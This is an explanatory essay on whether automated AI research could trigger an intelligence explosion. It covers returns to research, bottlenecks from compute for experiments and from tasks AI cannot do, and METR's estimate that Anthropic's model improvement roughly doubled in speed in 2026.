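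Changing the scale of a capability measure doesn't change how systems rank or when one overtakes another, as long as better systems still score higher than worse ones. For example, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and eight months later GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, became the first Chinese model to beat its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Apart from measurement error, the lag would still be eight months if Epoch AI exponentiated the index or took its logarithm.

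Claims about a percentage growth rate in intelligence can't be supported without a reason to prefer one scale for measuring it. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but anyone can make one by exponentiating a measure that grows linearly. His own evidence, that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and other fields, also depends on the choice of scale, so he needs to justify his choice as much as his opponents do.

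The growth exponent, p, is only slightly more robust. Replacing A with A^m, where m is positive, changes the exponent to 1 + (p − 1)/m. Squaring A, for example, changes an exponent of 2 to 1.5. An exponent below, equal to or above 1 stays so, which means exponential growth stays exponential and singular growth stays singular. Taking the logarithm of A, however, turns exponential growth (p = 1) into linear growth (p = 0).

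Even when the ECI rises in a straight line, each point may add more to AI's contribution to research than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large increase in how much research AI can do.

Measuring software efficiency avoids much of this difficulty. Computing power has its own units, so the amount needed for a fixed level of performance halves at the same pace whether people call that level 150 points or a two-hour time horizon. Estimating the returns to research, r, means counting doublings of this efficiency, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence either. It does require measuring research effort, which is harder when AI systems of changing quality do the research.

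## Whether each round of research yields enough to speed up the next

The simplest model of automated AI research assumes that AI does all the research and computing power stays constant. In this model, progress accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Nobody can observe fully automated research yet, so economists estimate r from years in which people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

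### Harder ideas in the chip industry

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. Chip density kept doubling about every two years while the number of researchers rose, so productivity must have fallen. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every industry, product and firm they studied.

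These figures imply a high value of r, even though they seem to count against an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5. If the chips had done all the research and nothing else had held it back, progress would have accelerated. Progress slows when ideas get harder to find and the research team stays the same size, but enough growth in the team can offset this.

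Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper by Bloom and colleagues objects to the word "harder", because each doubling adds about as much density as all the earlier ones combined. Other data suggest that ideas are not getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Fort and co-authors, who used more than four decades of records on American firms' research spending, patents and growth and found that, if anything, firms were getting more ideas per dollar. But a patent may represent a large advance or a trivial one, whereas Bloom and colleagues infer the yield of research from growth itself. For AI, too, the answer depends on what researchers count as output and as effort.

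### Dividing software growth by effort growth

For AI, output usually means software efficiency. Suppose that it triples every year and research effort also triples:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The natural logarithm, ln, converts a yearly multiple into a growth rate. With the values Cunningham and colleagues use, r is exactly at the threshold. If effort only doubled each year, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

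Neither the growth rate of AI software efficiency nor that of research effort is well established. Among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, Anson Ho and co-authors found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year, while Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that it grew 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. For all software improvements together, Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated 3.5-fold growth a year, and a later estimate by Ho was tenfold. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, though not all of them were researchers.

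| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Studies estimating r have not narrowed this range much. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the available methods and applied them to several kinds of software, including computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the results, explains that data tracking software research at frequent intervals are rare. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.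 Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. They consider a software explosion quite plausible at face value, but warn that the data on both research effort and its results are very imperfect.

Eth and Davidson estimated for Forethought that r was between 0.5 and 2, using the number of human researchers in each field to represent effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Their range extends below 1 partly because they allowed for the growth in computing power during those years.

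Even a precise value of r would leave the speed of an explosion uncertain, because r is only the ratio of λ, how much extra researchers help, to β, how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling of software takes 84% as long as the last. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long, so progress accelerates much more gently. Erdil and his co-authors cite two reviews of earlier estimates, which found that returns diminish fairly strongly as more researchers work at the same time, and less strongly as ideas accumulate. Those estimates mostly concern other kinds of research, but they are a reason to take low values of λ seriously.

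### Three effects in one loop

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, r is one of three factors in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of these effects is below 1, progress slows unless outside inputs grow.

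In the model, research effort depends on human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Each input is weighted by its share of spending, on the reasoning that a company trying to get the most research for its money will spend more on inputs that contribute more. For example, if salaries were 30% of the budget, 10% more researchers would increase research effort by 3%.

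Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect, since it lets a developer do twice as much with the same compute. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

With r equal to 1, the loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% for every point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

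The real figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic engineers later reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because people overestimate such gains and research needs more than engineers' labour.

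On these numbers, the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect was probably growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

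The result also depends on r. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and effort threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But tenfold growth fits the rest of the calibration badly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so if efficiency had grown tenfold, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year, at 4.5 points per doubling. It has risen by about 14. With threefold efficiency growth, the predicted rise is about 17 points, which is much closer.

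Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR, say they are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They also list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or computing power, or AI that improves only some kinds of algorithm. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts a long time.

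The calibration also leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loop, combined with the way progress in one research field helps others, can offset diminishing returns. So growth could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak by itself. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on software partly because the economic loop would be slower. AI companies' spending also still comes largely from investors, whose willingness to pay may not track how good the models are.

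### Naam's estimate

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength, so the disagreement is mostly about what numbers to put into the model.

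Naam's estimate corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2 for the three effects in their condition, compared with about 0.56 from the 9% figure. If we keep their values for r and for the effect of efficiency on capability, each point on the index would have to add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort to match Naam's estimate. Over 16 points, AI would then have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, not four times. A lower r would also reduce the product. With r at 0.5, for example, a gain of 3% to 6% a point would produce Naam's result.

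Naam argues, partly from OpenAI's own data, that the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research is weak. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, these data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam also expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress to require exponentially more computing power and money. Writing in September 2026, he saw no sign of acceleration. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

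A loop this weak would still speed up software progress while outside inputs kept growing. In a steady state, if the product of the three effects is s, feedback makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be with the same outside inputs alone. At Naam's values, that is 10% to 25% faster. At 0.56, it is more than twice as fast, although progress would slow down once the outside inputs stopped growing.

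The blogger and economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic and says that the case rests on many assumptions. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving a famous open problem. Both fields have answers that a computer can check, so AI systems can practise on them thousands of times. If Patel is right, Naam's estimate of the loop could be accurate today but soon be outdated.

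The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas side more with Naam. According to Smith, they found in November 2026 that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded from a model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but as with chips, it doesn't settle whether r is below 1.

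### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in estimates of r comes from how research effort is measured. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles and the computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. If only researchers count as effort, r is about 1.6. If researchers account for a third of spending and experiments for the rest, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year and r is just under 1.1. The first figure is higher because it leaves out the growth in computing power, which also contributed to the discoveries.

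Growth in training compute can inflate the measured yield of research too. Gundlach and co-authors found that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only as long as the level of algorithms, A, is smaller than training compute, T. Suppose A and T start equal and both double every year. Capability then quadruples each year, and dividing it by training compute shows algorithms improving twofold a year, with no sign of a limit. But if T stopped growing, further improvements in algorithms would achieve nothing, because A already equals T. An r estimated from those years would therefore be a poor guide to a software-only explosion, in which computing power is constant.

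However, past improvements may be biased toward algorithms that work well at large scale because researchers expected to have more computing power every year and looked for algorithms that would make use of it. If the supply of computing power were fixed, they might look for different improvements and find them.

Some of the progress attributed to algorithms may also have come from better data, which Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests might account for most software progress. Some of the gains from data, such as those from removing low-quality text before training, are probably one-off. AI systems could help with other improvements, such as creating practice problems for newer systems. But Ho also argues that some earlier analyses of a software explosion used estimates that were too conservative, so correcting for both wouldn't necessarily lower r.

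The period an estimate covers matters because AI has recently become part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 figure for efficiency growth, from before coding agents were widely used. They assume computing power for AI researchers was still a small part of spending. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of 2026 research effort that leaves out this growth will be too low, and the r calculated from it will be too high.

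### Why r might change

The division works only while efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate. If effort suddenly starts growing faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up. Suppose λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that the true r is 1.5, and effort and efficiency grow at continuous rates of 50% and 75% a year. If the growth rate of effort jumps to 100%, efficiency at first still grows at 75%, and the division gives 0.75. The result returns to 1.5 only as efficiency growth catches up. A company that had just begun increasing its research spending much faster would therefore seem to be getting poor returns, even if r hadn't changed. The same delay could make progress look unusually expensive during an investment boom like the current one.

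Applying a past value to AI researchers also assumes that they run out of ideas in the same way people do. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption because it lets them use data on human research. AI might instead work quickly through improvements that are easy to check, such as faster code, and make little progress on new designs that take months to evaluate. Some of the easily checked improvements can only go so far. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, further research can at most double the code's speed.

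They call the likely result a "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the total computing power needed by a quarter. Doubling it again saves only another eighth of the original total, which can never fall below half. The loop might look self-sustaining when measured during the first few improvements, but it would then weaken unless AI learned to improve the other process.

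Even if the feedback loop stayed strong, it might do little outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which make them useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the research. AI could therefore improve at an accelerating rate in coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at jobs that need judgement or hard-to-collect data.

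## Whether computing power or unautomated tasks would hold progress back

The returns to research, r, describe what happens when research effort as a whole increases, but better AI may increase only part of it. A company that added a million AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than before, and might still need people for some of the work. Anything research needs that AI can't supply could become a bottleneck.

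Suppose a research project takes nine days of thinking and programming and one day of waiting for a result that nobody can speed up. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days, so research goes about five times faster. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 days, and research goes about nine times faster. As in Thorstad's example of an algorithm, the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

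This kind of bottleneck allows a large speed-up at first but then weakens the feedback loop. Once AI does its part a hundred times faster, doubling its speed makes research only about 4% faster. The main candidates for the slow part are computing power for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and the time to train a new system.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers often can't tell from theory whether an idea will work, so they train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

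If the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. A company can easily replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse, when σ is high, but when σ is 0 it needs them in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for each frame.

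The usual formula for research effort, F, is:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power used for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI, and γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how many times faster research would go if labour grew and computing power didn't, assuming the two have equal weight and researchers never duplicate each other's work.

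| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the shortage of computing power puts a ceiling on the speed of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an intelligence explosion. They put the formula into Jones's equation and assumed that AI could fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed constant. The result depends on σ:

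- **Above 1**, growth is explosive if r is above 1, as in the simple model without experiments.
- **Exactly 1**, r multiplied by the weight of labour, 1 − γ, has to be above 1. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds, for example, r has to be above 3.
- **Below 1**, growth is explosive only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

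### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, labour can easily replace computing power, and a fixed number of chips would not prevent an explosion.

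They also tried counting experiments instead of raw computing power, because the largest models keep growing and an experiment may have to be nearly as large to show whether an idea will work on them. With this measure, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that more labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

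An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much per employee and making its largest training run a hundred times bigger. A tenfold fall in the relative price of raw computing power has led to a hundredfold rise in its use per employee, so σ is 2 on that measure. But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many of them per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with labour, so σ is 0 on this measure.

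Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the higher estimate. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

The lower estimate relies on weaker data, however. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at a constant, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments. An error in the ratio could bias σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

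The two measures disagreed in every check that Whitfill and Wu ran. With DeepMind's data alone, for example, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. The higher estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but in their model a σ of 0.89 leads to the opposite conclusion from a σ of 2.58. The 0.89 estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of 1.

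### Smaller and better experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given size on the same hardware. Better software would therefore increase both the AI workforce and the number of experiments. If it doubled both, research effort would double whatever the value of σ, and growth would be explosive whenever r was above 1.

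This reply fails if experiments have to be as large as the largest models. Better algorithms let a company do more with each experiment, but also with its largest training run, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same.

Forethought doubts that experiments have to be so large. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to large models. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

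There is also evidence that small experiments miss the most important discoveries. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study that sorted improvements in language models by whether they work at every scale or only in large models. One improvement, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed of little use on the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. In the study's tests on a small model, three improvements that work at every scale together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. Josephson suggests that perhaps 99% of the total gains came from improvements that depend on scale.

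That figure is rough. The team tested only one small model, so it relied partly on published research to decide which improvements need scale. It also looked only at pretraining, although later stages of training often use smaller models.

In reply to Forethought's historical argument, Josephson argues that the leading companies' "small" experiments have become large. An experiment on a few hundred advanced chips is small beside a full training run, but it may be large enough to show which ideas work at scale. This explains why progress continued, but it also makes the bottleneck look less severe. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing today could still run many experiments of that size. It would have trouble only with ideas whose benefits appear at scales too large for it to test often.

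AI might also choose experiments better. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas and stop each experiment as soon as the result is clear. Most of the gain would come only once. If half of all experiments are a waste, avoiding them doubles the number of useful ones, and further planning can't double it again. A company short of chips could also shift to research on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which needs less computing power.

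Economists' estimates of σ from other industries are mostly below 1. One study of American manufacturing put it at 0.7, which would mean that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds any limit below tenfold implausible and thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. It notes that the ratio of labour to equipment in factories usually varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The factory estimates also cover only the number of workers, not how intelligent they are or how fast they think.

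These are good reasons not to apply the factory figures directly to AI, but they don't provide a better estimate. Forethought's own range comes from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. In 2025 it gave a 10–40% chance that an explosion would happen despite the bottleneck. It defined an explosion as better software alone achieving the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments on AI research itself are now the best way to get better evidence.

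### Tasks that AI can't do

Another possible bottleneck is the research that still needs people. Tadepalli's model, which separates AI's capability from its efficiency, puts two ceilings on research effort:

research effort ≤ L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

research effort ≤ L + X

In this model, L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is AI's capability (the share of tasks it can do), and X is the work AI does, measured in human researchers. The parameter σ (sigma) describes how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another.

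The first ceiling rises as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of them, and people move to the remaining tenth. If σ is 0, research effort can rise at most tenfold, however cheap AI becomes. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it can rise about 370-fold, because additional work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the others. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks, the ceiling at the same σ rises to about 2,200-fold.

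The other ceiling depends on efficiency, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power. If a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing power for AI to do the work of 1,000 more, its research effort can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, even if AI can do almost every task.

For each ceiling, Tadepalli calculates a version of r, the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For efficiency, he counts doublings of X because L is constant. Both values of r have to be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

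He estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling cost of running AI models that reach a given score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Combining this with three estimates of training efficiency gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are just above 1.

For capability, he starts from the recent growth of METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do.

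| | Returns | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor for a precise forecast. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. This is surprising because sceptics usually worry about the tasks AI can't do rather than the cost of those it can. The estimated returns to efficiency are a fragile basis for predicting an explosion, since a fall of about 6% would bring them down to the threshold.

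The estimate for capability may be too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that take longer. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of the judgement that research requires. Tadepalli's estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work depends on only 15 tasks, which took people more than four hours each. When he includes every task longer than an hour, the figure falls to about 30%.

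Some research might also always need people. If a twentieth of it did, progress in this model would eventually slow. At σ = 0.61, it would slow only as research effort approached 2,200 times what the human researchers could do alone, but at σ = 0 research effort could reach only 20 times that level. Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of the whole economy because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks.

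On the other hand, the model may understate what AI could do. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency. AI also never takes over all the work in the model, though some experts expect it to do so within a few years.

### The two meanings of σ

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 almost rules out an explosion. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1 and still finds an explosion in about half of his simulations. Both results can be right because σ describes a different substitution in each model.

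Whitfill and Wu ask whether labour can replace computing power for experiments. If it can't, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on research that more AI researchers can't raise. Tadepalli asks whether work on one research task can replace work on another. His model also fixes the number of people, but as AI improves, fewer research tasks require them, so the ceiling keeps rising. Even if σ were 0, the returns to capability would be about 1.35 on his central figures, still above the threshold.

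Whitfill and Wu's objection still applies to Tadepalli's model, though, because the model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for experiments and training. A company could meet both of his conditions and still have thousands of AI researchers waiting for results. The two uses also compete, because a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run experiments.

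### The time it takes to train a new system

Even with enough chips, developers have to train a new system before it can help with research. If training always took three months, as it did for leading systems in 2025, a company could train at most four generations from scratch each year.

Eth and Davidson answer that training can get shorter as algorithms improve. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can do the next run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time would stay under 20 months however many runs there were, or under eight months if each run took 25% less time. The time per generation would then shrink fast enough for singular growth, unless the runs reached a minimum length.

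Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could have made the next system more capable. If algorithms double in efficiency between runs and each run is 25% shorter, the next system gets 1.5 times as much effective training as the last, instead of twice as much. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that r might not stay above 1 if companies also had to make every run shorter. They think training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

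The delay from retraining matters most when growth would otherwise be very sudden. In the most extreme of Forethought's retraining simulations, capability becomes infinite after 1.3 months without retraining and after 4.6 months if the first training run takes 100 days.

The three-month length of a training run is also partly a choice. Eth and Davidson note that developers weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing power. If progress were so fast that a system was out of date within weeks, developers would have a strong reason to accept a shorter run and a less thoroughly trained system.

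### Competing uses for the same gains

The answers to all three bottlenecks rely on better algorithms, but a company has to choose how to use the gains. If its training algorithms became twice as efficient, it could train an equally capable system with half the computing power. This would shorten training and reduce the computing power needed to test ideas at full scale, which would ease two of the bottlenecks. But the new system couldn't do any research tasks that the old one couldn't, so the work left to people would eventually hold progress back.

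Alternatively, the company could use the whole gain to train a more capable system. AI could then take over more of the research, but training would take as long as before, and full-scale experiments would need as much computing power. The company could also split the gain, but then each bottleneck would ease more slowly. A calculation that considers one bottleneck at a time can therefore count the same improvement more than once, making an explosion look easier than it would be.

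## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI already speeds up AI research, the companies that use it most should be improving their models faster than before. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was the main cause. Other tests suggest that AI helps mostly by making people faster, because it still does poorly at open-ended research on its own.

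### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

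The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points after October 2025 with how fast they gained them between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

From this and other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an easily checked result. The team said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

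METR dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change in the rate more plausible than a single jump.

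Anthropic's own estimate had been only a little lower. In an August 2026 document reported by Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. Brinsa adds that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 times, and that METR calculated 1.97 times from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Some outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

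### How firm the factor of two is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the result also depends on how METR assumes difficulty varies from task to task. Points on the index, like Elo points, have no natural size, so changing this assumption can make recent gains look larger or smaller than earlier ones. Other assumptions give speed-ups ranging from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

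The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The choice of comparison period also makes Anthropic's pace since late 2025 look more impressive, because the company had a relatively slow stretch before then. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, whose scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about halfway through METR's comparison period.

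By a rough calculation, reasoning models could explain part of the acceleration that METR measured, but probably not a factor of 1.9. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. A company that switched from the first rate to the second halfway through the comparison period would have averaged 10 points a year. If it then continued at 14, it would seem to have sped up 1.4-fold, even though its pace hadn't changed since the switch.

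### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

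Computing power for experiments is another possible cause, and METR's conclusion about training compute does not rule it out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also uses K times as much computing power for research, progress becomes K times as fast. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

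Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. The company could probably have afforded it, since Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. How much of the gain came from extra computing power matters for an intelligence explosion, because self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more chips, and a speed-up that depends on extra experiments would not. This holds even if Anthropic added the computing power only because AI had made it more useful, which would be a reason to credit AI with the whole gain.

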